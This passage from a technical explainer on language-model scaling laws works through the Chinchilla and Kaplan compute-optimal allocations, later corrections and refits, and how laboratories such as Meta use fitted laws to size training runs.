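Substituting D = C / 6N once more and solving for N gives

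N_opt = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β))

D_opt = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)).

The numerator is β in the exponent for N and α in the exponent for D. If α is large, the parameter term falls quickly as N grows, so a modest increase in N keeps it in balance with the data term, and more of the new compute should go into data. If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, whatever the values of A and B.

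The paper reports an exponent of 0.46 for N, but its published coefficients give 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.45 because they are rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in comments in the source file of Hoffmann et al.: E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. These values give 0.46 and reproduce the original projection of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, whereas the rounded coefficients give 32 billion.

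The formula also implies that both reducible terms shrink as C^(−αβ / (α + β)), or about C^−0.154, when compute is allocated optimally. Ten times the compute therefore removes 30% of the reducible loss. But most of the loss at Gopher's budget is irreducible, so ten times the compute would lower an optimal model's total loss only from 1.93 to 1.86 nats, or by 4%. Kaplan's law for compute, which has no constant E, predicts that the loss falls by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute.

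### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

To test their prediction, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares the published formula's predictions for Gopher, Chinchilla and the optimum it gives for Gopher's compute budget.

| | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Irreducible loss | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
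| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Formula's optimum | 32 | 2,980 | 1.69 | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.931 |

Chinchilla's advantage comes entirely from the data term. Cutting the model to a quarter of Gopher's size raises the parameter term by 0.031 nats, but the extra text lowers the data term by 0.088 nats. The loss falls by 0.057 nats overall, which raises the average probability of the correct token by about 6%. With the unrounded coefficients, it falls by 0.046 nats.

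By the condition above, 1% more tokens would have lowered Gopher's loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters, so Gopher was much too large for its compute budget. For Chinchilla the ratio is 1.6, so by this formula it was also too large. It has more than twice as many parameters as the formula's optimum, but its predicted loss is only 0.006 nats higher.

By C = 6ND, Chinchilla used 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, 17% more than Gopher's 5.04 × 10²³, although Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two models as having used the same compute. A model of Gopher's size trained on 17% more tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.983, so the extra compute may account for about a fifth of Chinchilla's predicted gain over Gopher.

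### Twenty tokens per parameter

Chinchilla trained on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, which became a popular rule for choosing the length of a training run. An allocation exponent of 0.50 means only that the best ratio stays the same as compute grows, and the value of that ratio depends on the height of the fitted lines. The next table gives the ratios implied by the study's projected token counts.

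| Parameters | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The rule that parameters and data should grow equally comes from the first two approaches. As the model grows 2,500 times larger, the ratio of training tokens to parameters barely changes in Approach 1 but more than quadruples in Approach 3.

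The closed-form solution shows why. Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives

D / N = (1 / G²) × (C / 6)^((α − β) / (α + β)).

With the unrounded coefficients, the exponent on compute is only 0.087. But C / 6 is about 10²³ at Gopher's budget, and raising that to the power of 0.087 gives 100. Multiplying by 1 / G², which is 0.59, gives 59 tokens per parameter. A small gap between α and β therefore has a large effect on the recommended amount of data. If α and β were equal, the ratio of tokens to parameters would be (B / A)^(1/α), which does not depend on compute. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with an exponent of 0.35, B would then have to be about 2.85 times A to give a ratio of 20. In the published fit, A and B are almost the same.

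Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the third approach favored smaller models. They attributed this to the Huber loss, which treated many low-compute runs as outliers and so put more weight on the larger runs. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the discrepancy to a fault in the fitting, and their corrected fit also gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

All three approaches implied that the largest models of the time were trained on far too little data. By the estimates from Approach 1, a model the size of GPT-3 would be optimal only if trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, using 6.7 times Gopher's compute. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute to be optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that collecting larger, high-quality datasets deserved more attention.

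### A direct comparison at 10²¹ FLOP

Before relying on their laws at Gopher's scale, the team tested them against Kaplan's at a much smaller budget of 10²¹ FLOP. For that budget, Kaplan's law gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and Approach 1 gives 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size (4.74 billion and 2.80 billion), using the same batch size, peak learning rate and depth-to-width ratio for both. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens, finished with a lower loss than the larger one, trained on about 35 billion.

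This was a clean comparison, but the two laws differ little at that budget, where the parametric formula predicts a loss gap of only 0.02 nats. The difference grows with scale because the exponents differ. At Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, an exponent of 0.73 raises the model size from 4.68 billion parameters to about 480 billion, while an exponent of 0.50 raises it from 2.86 billion to 69 billion. The largest IsoFLOP budget was also 190 times smaller than Gopher's, so only a large run could show whether the laws still held at Gopher's scale.

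### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three approaches put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the upper end of that range, partly because a larger model needs less text. Chinchilla has the same 80 layers as Gopher and half the width, which gives it a quarter of the parameters.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
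| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, five examples given) | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, against 43.9% for GPT-3. A group of competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after the paper appeared. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also scored higher than Megatron-Turing NLG, which has over seven times as many parameters, on most of the tests the two had in common.

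The gains were uneven, at around ten points on factual questions and reading comprehension but close to zero on some tests of common sense. The formula predicts only the average loss over a large body of text, so it can't explain this pattern.

Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages. They were less concerned about this overlap for MMLU and BIG-bench.

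The two models also differed in ways other than allocation. Chinchilla used a slightly different tokenizer and mix of data, kept a higher-precision copy of the weights during training, and replaced Adam with AdamW. These changes probably raised the scores somewhat, and the study doesn't separate their effect from that of allocation at full scale. They are unlikely to account for most of a gain this large, especially since the smaller comparison at 10²¹ FLOP also favored a smaller model trained on more data.

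Running Chinchilla also takes a quarter of Gopher's compute for each token processed or generated, and a quarter of the memory for its weights. Fine-tuning it brings the same proportional savings.

Within weeks, Google released PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 768 billion tokens, and it outperformed Chinchilla on a range of tasks. This was consistent with the scaling law, since PaLM had used about five times as much compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, predicted that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of PaLM's budget. The published formula gives a loss of 1.937 for Chinchilla, 1.925 for PaLM and 1.888 for the proposed alternative. DeepMind did not report training the alternative model to test this prediction.

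### Limits that the study named

Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none at scales between those two and their smaller experiments. They trained Chinchilla once. The comparison shows that 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 280 billion for that compute budget, but it can't show that 70 billion was the best choice, or even that it was better than the 40 billion estimated with Approach 3.

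All the scaling runs used less than one epoch (a full pass over the training data), so the laws apply when new text is always available. Chinchilla itself repeated some text, with its 1.4 trillion tokens including 1.24 passes over the web pages that made up nearly half of its training mix and 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. The study does not estimate how useful repeated tokens are for developers with less text.

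The best model size did not follow a perfect power law. Hoffmann et al. fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the envelope in Approach 1, and the slopes differed. At high compute, the best size grew more slowly than a single line would predict. They left this curvature out of their projections and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets.

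## Why the two studies differ and how precisely the optimum is known

Kaplan and Hoffmann studied the same kind of model trained on similar text, so the gap between their exponents, 0.73 and 0.50, probably comes from how the teams ran and analyzed their experiments. Later work traces most of the gap to the small models in Kaplan's study, whose compute the team undercounted and whose training settings suited larger models. Later studies have supported the exponent of 0.50 better, but researchers know the best number of tokens per parameter much less precisely than the popular figure of 20 suggests.

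### The schedule explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to Kaplan's use of one 131-billion-token learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. They argued that losses recorded early in that schedule made short runs look less effective than they were. If this effect was strongest at small budgets, Kaplan would have underestimated the best model size there and overestimated how quickly it grows with compute.

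The Chinchilla paper also points to model size as a reason for the difference. Most of its models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. The best model size plotted against compute curves slightly on log-log axes, so fits to smaller and larger models can give different slopes.

The Chinchilla paper's evidence on schedules was that runs finished with a higher loss when the cosine schedule was too long for the run. This doesn't establish that the schedule changes the best allocation. If a poor schedule raised the loss of every model at a given budget by the same amount, the whole IsoFLOP profile would move up and its lowest point would stay at the same model size.

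### Removing the causes in turn

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting suspected faults one after another. They analyzed over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets. OpenWebText2 resembles Kaplan's data, and RefinedWeb is a much larger collection of web pages. They located the best model size at each of twelve compute budgets, which doubled from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

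They set out to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found in their raw results, before their correction for batch size reduced it to 0.73. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Experiment | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
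|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The largest single change came from counting the last layer's compute. This layer multiplies each token's final vector by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, to score each possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute count, perhaps because the same matrix also served as the embedding table, which they had excluded from N. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, but the last layer's multiplication takes a lot. The last layer holds 94% of the weights in N in Porian's smallest model, but only 8% in the largest.

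A short calculation shows why this omission steepens the line. Suppose the best D really grows in proportion to N. Between Porian's smallest and largest models, both then grow 174-fold and the true exponent is 0.50. Without the last layer, N appears to grow 2,495-fold, from 0.33 million to 826 million, while D still grows 174-fold. The apparent exponent is then

ln 2,495 / ln (2,495 × 174) = 0.60.

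Models that appear to use equal compute in Kaplan's count use different amounts. The smallest model uses almost 16 times the compute that Kaplan's count gives it. This makes small models look too good at low budgets, which further steepens the line.

Warmup caused a similar distortion. Kaplan's learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, regardless of model size. At Porian's smallest budget, a model with 5 million parameters can train on only about 400 million tokens, so its learning rate would never reach the intended peak. The best choice at low budgets was therefore a smaller model that could train long enough to get past the warmup. Once budgets were large enough for warmup not to matter, the best number of tokens grew slowly and the best model size grew fast.

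Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to N tokens, one for each parameter. In a separate test of a model with 108 million parameters trained on 2.1 billion tokens, warmups between N/4 and 8N gave losses within about 0.02 nats of each other. A warmup of 16N, slightly longer than Kaplan's, raised the loss by 0.05 nats.

### Decay has little effect on the allocation

Porian and colleagues tested Hoffmann's explanation by giving each combination of model size and budget its own cosine schedule. This lowered the exponent by only 0.03 and left most of the remaining gap. Their final experiment used no learning-rate decay and still gave exponents of 0.518 and 0.497, so careful decay is not essential for finding the Chinchilla allocation.

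Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if "schedule" includes warmup, since Kaplan's fixed warmup did distort the result. However, their test varied only the decay, and most later researchers took their explanation to be about decay.

In Porian's experiments, learning-rate decay still lowered the loss substantially, especially at larger budgets, and the loss seemed to fall faster with compute. A change to the training recipe can evidently leave the best allocation almost unchanged while changing how loss falls with compute.

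### Learning rate, batch size and β₂

The last correction by Porian and colleagues was to retune settings that Kaplan and colleagues had kept nearly the same for all models. With Kaplan's batch of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan's team knew the batch was too large for such runs, but had adjusted for it with the formula for C_min instead of retuning.

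They ran 642 short training runs on models with 5 million to 221 million parameters, varying the learning rate, the batch size and Adam's β₂. They fitted power laws for the best learning rate and batch size to the results from models with up to 108 million parameters, then used these laws to choose settings for all 16 models. Some of the resulting values are below.

| Parameters (millions) | Learning rate | Batch size (tokens) | β₂ |
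|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.013 | 41,000 | 0.99 |
| 28 | 0.0074 | 131,000 | 0.99 |
| 108 | 0.0047 | 328,000 | 0.99 |
| 220 | 0.0038 | 524,000 | 0.95 |
| 901 | 0.0024 | 1,311,000 | 0.95 |

Over this range, the learning rate falls roughly as N^(−1/3) and the batch size rises roughly as N^(2/3). Doubling the model size therefore lowers the learning rate by about 20% and raises the batch size by about 60%. Kaplan's batch size matches the value for a model with 220 million parameters but is 13 times too large for one with 5 million.

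Adam's running average of squared gradients covers about 20 steps when β₂ is 0.95 and about 100 when it is 0.99. Small batches give noisy gradients, so they need the longer average. When Porian and colleagues looked only at runs with β₂ = 0.95, the best batch size stopped shrinking for small models and no longer followed a clean power law.

They then checked the laws on a model with 901 million parameters, more than four times the size of the largest in the sweep. Of the 13 combinations of learning rate and batch size they tried, the one the laws predicted would be best gave the lowest loss, 2.943 nats.

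Porian and colleagues found a best batch size, with worse results both above and below it. This conflicts with the theory behind Kaplan's C_min, which implies that any batch well below the critical size should use data about equally efficiently. They suggested that β₂ or other settings might need further tuning at small batch sizes, so the conflict may not be fundamental.

The tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, so the chosen settings could favor models trained at that ratio and help reproduce Chinchilla's answer. To test for this bias, Porian and colleagues used losses from partway through the runs to estimate what separate tuning for each ratio would have achieved. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value.

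A larger limitation is how far the line is extrapolated. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the fitted line predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's, but that budget is about 23,000 times the largest one used in the fit. This one match doesn't show that the line is accurate to 15% in general.

### Deriving the gap from parameter counts

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They started from Chinchilla's formula for the loss and calculated what Kaplan's team would have measured if the formula were true, given that the team used small models and didn't count embedding parameters.

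The argument depends on how the two kinds of parameters grow. If depth increases in proportion to width, the number of parameters outside the embeddings grows as width cubed. The embedding table has one vector per vocabulary entry, so it grows only in proportion to width. Total parameters N_T therefore follow from non-embedding parameters N as

N_T = N + ωN^(1/3).

Fitting this formula to the Chinchilla models gave ω ≈ 47,500. With that value, a model has equal numbers of embedding and non-embedding parameters when there are about 10 million of each. The smallest model in Kaplan's range, with 790 non-embedding parameters, would have about 440,000 parameters in total. At the top of the range, embeddings add only about 3%.

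For the smallest models, almost all parameters are embeddings, so N_T grows roughly as N^(1/3). The parameter term in Chinchilla's formula, A / N_T^α, then falls only as N^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 in the formula for the allocation exponent gives

a = β / (α/3 + β) = 0.76,

using corrected values of α and β from a later refit of the Chinchilla data. For very large models, the embeddings become negligible and the exponent returns to 0.51. The relationship between these extremes is not a power law, but a straight line fitted across part of it can look convincing.

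Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models spanning Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law relating optimal model size to compute. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's original coefficients and 0.78 with the corrected ones, both close to Kaplan's 0.73.

They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Tuning the learning rate for each model lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49. Matching the cosine schedule to several different run lengths raised it slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation predicts a fall. The models had a context length of only 16 tokens, so the experiment is better as a check on the algebra than as evidence about practical language models.

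### Where the two accounts agree

In both accounts, the largest source of the gap is the vocabulary matrix, described either as missing embedding parameters or as missing last-layer compute. Both also find that small models need a suitable learning rate and that learning-rate decay is not the main explanation for the gap.

Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much the miscount explains by itself. Pearce and Song get from an exponent of 0.50 to about Kaplan's 0.73 just by counting parameters as Kaplan did and using small models, and they don't consider warmup. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 by restoring both the miscount and the long warmup. They kept their tuned settings because they reasoned that Kaplan's 0.73 already included a correction for batch size.

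Porian's account is more convincing on this point because it rests on experiments near Kaplan's scale that used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's. Its estimate of the effect of tuning also hardly depends on the order of the corrections. On RefinedWeb, tuning lowered the exponent by 0.118 when applied before the other corrections, and by 0.105 when applied after the changes to the compute count and warmup. The miscount is more severe for smaller models, and Pearce and Song's simulation includes models far smaller than Porian's. This may be why the simulation leaves none of the difference for warmup to explain.

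All three faults matter less at larger scale. The last layer becomes a small part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and imperfect settings hurt large models less. Kaplan's team measured a steep slope because their models were small. Developers then relied on that slope for GPT-3 and its successors, which were large enough that the faults had nearly disappeared.

The miscount also helps explain why the two studies reported different loss exponents. Without the batch-size correction, Kaplan's loss fell as C^−0.057, while in Chinchilla's original formula the reducible loss falls as C^−0.155. Pearce and Song fitted a pure power law to their simulated data, leaving out embeddings and the constant E, and got an exponent between −0.066 and −0.069. They recommend that future studies count all parameters and include the constant.

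Training settings can also distort this slope. In Porian's experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets, but barely changed it at the largest. Badly tuned small runs can therefore make loss appear to fall faster with compute than it would under good settings. Only the tuned runs followed a curve that predicted larger runs well. That curve had an exponent of about 0.1 for the reducible loss.

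### What was wrong with the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla study's third approach, the fitted formula, recommended far more tokens per parameter than the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to repeat that fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper that plots each run as a colored dot. Each dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats.

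The published formula fitted these runs poorly, partly because β was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a run of 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the predicted data term 13% too large.

The other was a fault in the fitting program, which one of Hoffmann's lead authors later confirmed. The program was supposed to adjust the five constants until the total error over all runs stopped improving. But the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the result hundreds of times smaller. Further improvements were then small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule before it reached the best fit.

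The same fault made the reported uncertainty far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on 100 random subsets of their data and looking at how much the answers varied. Each repeat also stopped early, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the answers were almost identical. Their 80% interval for the exponent of N was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would need about 600,000 training runs.

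Their corrected fit, with standard errors in the last column, is as follows.

| Constant | Hoffmann, unrounded | Corrected fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for N | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The estimate of B is very uncertain, but a change in β can largely offset a change in B. A larger B raises the data term and a larger β lowers it, so many pairs of values fit the measured runs about equally well. This can also make fits unstable when researchers fit a separate formula for each optimizer.

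The corrected irreducible loss is also higher, so there is less reducible loss to remove, but ten times the compute now removes 34% of it instead of 30%.

### What the coefficients imply for Gopher's budget

The effect of these errors is easiest to see at a single budget. For Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, C / 6 is 9.6 × 10²². With the rounded coefficients, the closed-form solution from the Chinchilla study gives

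G = (0.34 × 406.4 / (0.28 × 410.7))^(1/0.62) = 1.34

N = 1.34 × (9.6 × 10²²)^(0.28/0.62) = 32 billion

D = 9.6 × 10²² / N = 3.0 trillion.

The same calculation with the other sets of coefficients completes this table.

| Method | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | 67 | 1.5 | 22 |
| Approach 2 | 63 | 1.4 | 22 |
| Approach 3, rounded coefficients | 32 | 3.0 | 93 |
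| Approach 3, unrounded coefficients | 40 | 2.4 | 59 |
| Approach 3, corrected fit | 72 | 1.3 | 18 |

Rounding changes the allocation exponent by only 0.005, but the exponent applies to a number close to 10²³, so N falls by 23%. A small change in G offsets a little of that reduction. Using such a formula for a large run requires coefficients to at least four decimal places, and even then the statistical uncertainty is usually larger than the rounding error.

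The corrected fit agrees with Approaches 1 and 2, which supports the choice of 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla. It can also be used to estimate how much compute the earlier mistake would waste. By the corrected formula, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would have a loss only 0.007 nats above the optimum. But loss falls so slowly with compute at this scale that an optimally divided run would reach the same loss with 20% less compute. With the unrounded coefficients, 11% of the compute would be wasted.

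The uncertainty in the exponents matters more at larger budgets. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected coefficients give about 16 tokens per parameter, but Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with ratios from 4 to 40. The best model could therefore have from about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

### Five runs out of 245

Even that range depends on which runs are included in the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. They also published a fit that includes these runs, with an exponent of 0.512 for N, and concluded that including them made little difference.

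However, that exponent doesn't match the other constants in the same fit. With α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, the exponent β / (α + β) is 0.57. At Gopher's budget, those constants give an optimum of about 123 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, or 6 tokens per parameter.

Czech and colleagues found nearly the same exponent, 0.567, when they tested their own fitting program on 217 of the reconstructed runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP. Their coefficients also imply an optimal model size of about 124 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget.

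Leaving out the five runs makes good sense, since no developer would train a large model on so little text and the formula fits such runs poorly. Still, the five runs are only 2% of the data, and including them can raise the estimated optimum from 72 billion parameters to well over 100 billion. If the fit without them is right, choosing the larger model would waste about 10% of the compute.

Errors in the parameter counts matter less. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the counts Hoffmann's team listed differ from those a standard formula gives for the listed layers and widths, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. Refitting with either set of counts, or with a third set from a modified formula, still gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

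They then distorted the model sizes to see what would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed only A, not the exponents. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters had a much larger effect, because it changes small models by a greater percentage than large ones. As the added amount went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near 0.37, this lowers the exponent for N from about 0.65 to 0.43. Kaplan's omission of embeddings was an error of this kind, and it shifted the exponent for N in the same direction as subtracting parameters did in this test.

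### Errors from fitting parabolas

Approach 2 needs only the lowest point of each IsoFLOP profile and no formula for the whole range of N and D, but its parabolas misplace that point even with noiseless data. Czech and colleagues identified three sources of this error.

One source of error is that the profile is asymmetrical when α and β differ. If they are equal, the profile is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis and the parabola's minimum is in the right place.

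A wider range of model sizes makes this worse, because a parabola matches the true curve only near the minimum. With Chinchilla's published exponents, using models within a factor of 2 of the best size gives a 0.3% error in the predicted number of tokens, and using models within a factor of 16 gives a 5.1% error. In a hypothetical case where α is three times β, the errors are 1.7% and 23%.

The remaining source of error is a range that isn't centered on the optimum, which is hard to avoid because researchers don't know the optimum in advance. If the center is off by the same factor at every budget, the predicted sizes are off by a constant factor, but the exponent is still correct. If that factor drifts as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. In simulations that combined these effects, the error in the predicted number of tokens reached 35%.

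Published profiles from the Chinchilla study, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3 all show signs of poor centering. To estimate the wasted compute, Czech and colleagues recovered the Llama 3 data from its published figure. They compared the parabola method with a fit of the full formula at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters). The parabola method gave an optimum with about 60% more tokens than the full formula, and therefore a smaller model. The estimated waste was 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million at $2 per hour for each H100 processor, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

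That figure assumes the fit of the full formula is correct. It also comes more from problems in the particular data than from the unavoidable error of fitting a parabola. Czech and colleagues simulated narrow profiles with drifting centers on the Llama 3 formula, whose α and β are nearly equal, and the waste was only 0.2%. When they removed badly centered points and nearly flat profiles from the real data, the two methods gave almost the same answer. For the Chinchilla data, the same cleaning reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

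### A more reliable way to fit the formula

Czech and colleagues propose fitting the full formula with a method that avoids its usual numerical problems, called Variable Projection with Non-negative Least Squares (VPNLS). If α and β are known, then N^−α and D^−β are known numbers for each run, and the loss is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Least squares can then find the best E, A and B exactly, so the program has to search over only α and β instead of all five constants. It tries a grid of pairs, solves for the other three constants at each one, and refines the best pair.

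A comparison of VPNLS with parabolas and the procedure from the Chinchilla study used simulated data with noise, unequal exponents and drifting centers, with 9,216 fits for each method. The worst error in the exponent for N was 716% with parabolas, 44% with the Chinchilla procedure, and 34% with VPNLS. These conditions were deliberately difficult, but parabolas also did worse under ideal ones, where the variance of their estimates was about eight times higher.

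VPNLS and a careful version of Approach 3 had about the same typical errors. Most of the improvement therefore comes from fitting the full formula, and VPNLS mainly makes that easier to do reliably. Neither method helps if the formula is wrong.

### Whether the formula has the right shape

Recent evidence suggests that Chinchilla's formula is only approximately right. It adds a term for N to a term for D, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public set of 404 training runs and found that increasing N and D together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate improvements. The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the range but off by several percent where a model had very little or very much data for its size.

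Their alternative adds one constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k.

When k is 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. Any other value makes the effect of data depend on model size, as it did in Kaplan's formula for overfitting. The best allocation still minimizes the sum inside the brackets, so the closed-form solution is the same function of A, B, α and β, but refitting changes their values.

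Videau and colleagues used 134 of their own runs to test how well each formula predicted the loss of three larger models trained on more data. The average error was 5.17% with Chinchilla's formula and 0.70% with theirs. On the larger public set, their formula reduced the error only from 2.46% to 2.31%, although it did clearly better than Chinchilla's when only N or only D went beyond the fitted range.

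The two formulas also imply different allocations, and the gap widens with compute. For the largest current training runs, their predicted tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 100, which at a fixed budget means a tenfold difference in model size. The new formula followed the measured optimum more closely, but those measurements come from much smaller budgets, so the hundredfold gap is an extrapolation.

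## Using the laws to divide a compute budget and to forecast

Laboratories planning a large training run usually fit their own scaling law rather than use a published one, because the constants depend on the tokenizer, the data and the rest of the training recipe. Even the optimizer can shift the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A laboratory trains many small models with its own recipe, finds the best model size at several small compute budgets, and extrapolates to the budget of the large run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this procedure.

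### From small runs to a large one

The budget depends on the hardware. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 processors, each sustaining about 400 trillion floating-point operations per second. At that speed, using the budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 67 days of uninterrupted training.

For the sweep, Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Each run warmed up for 2,000 steps, then followed a cosine schedule down to a tenth of its peak learning rate, which depended on the model's size. The batch size depended on the budget and ranged from 250,000 to 4 million tokens. The team then used Chinchilla's Approach 2, fitting a parabola to each IsoFLOP profile, and found that the best number of training tokens for a compute budget C grew as C^0.53.

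Extending that trend to a budget 3,800 times larger than any in the sweep gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, about twice Chinchilla's ratio. Meta noticed that the profiles became flatter as the budget grew, so a small error in model size would raise the loss only slightly, and settled on 405 billion parameters. At that size, the budget allows 15.6 trillion tokens by C = 6ND. The parabolas may have biased the estimate, as Czech and colleagues later argued.

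Meta extrapolated the learning rate as well as N and D. The 405-billion-parameter model had a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the lowest peak in the sweep, so Meta was relying on its rule for adjusting the learning rate to hold at a much larger scale.

Meta used similar experiments to choose its training data. For each candidate mix, the team trained several small models and used them to predict how a large model would perform on that mix. It then tested a candidate on a larger model. The final mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

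### One budget under both laws

Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP shows how much the choice of law matters. Kaplan and colleagues give the best model size as

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C_min^0.73,

with C_min in PF-days. The budget is 6,667 PF-days. A run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum compute, so C_min is half of that, or 3,333 PF-days. Then

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × 3,333^0.73 = 485 billion

D = 5.76 × 10²³ / (6 × 485 × 10⁹) = 198 billion.

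The same steps at 10²¹ FLOP give 4.68 billion parameters, the size Hoffmann and colleagues quoted for Kaplan's law in their small-scale comparison. The next table compares this result with Chinchilla's Approach 1 and gives losses from the corrected Chinchilla fit.

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla, Approach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 485 billion | 67 billion |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 1.5 trillion |
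| Tokens per parameter | 0.4 | 22 |
| Predicted loss | 2.01 | 1.97 |

The gap of 0.04 nats corresponds to a large difference in compute. By the corrected fit, a well-divided run would reach a loss of 2.01 with about 30% of the budget, so Kaplan's allocation needs 3.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. This ratio is called a compute multiplier, and forecasters use it to measure all kinds of improvements.

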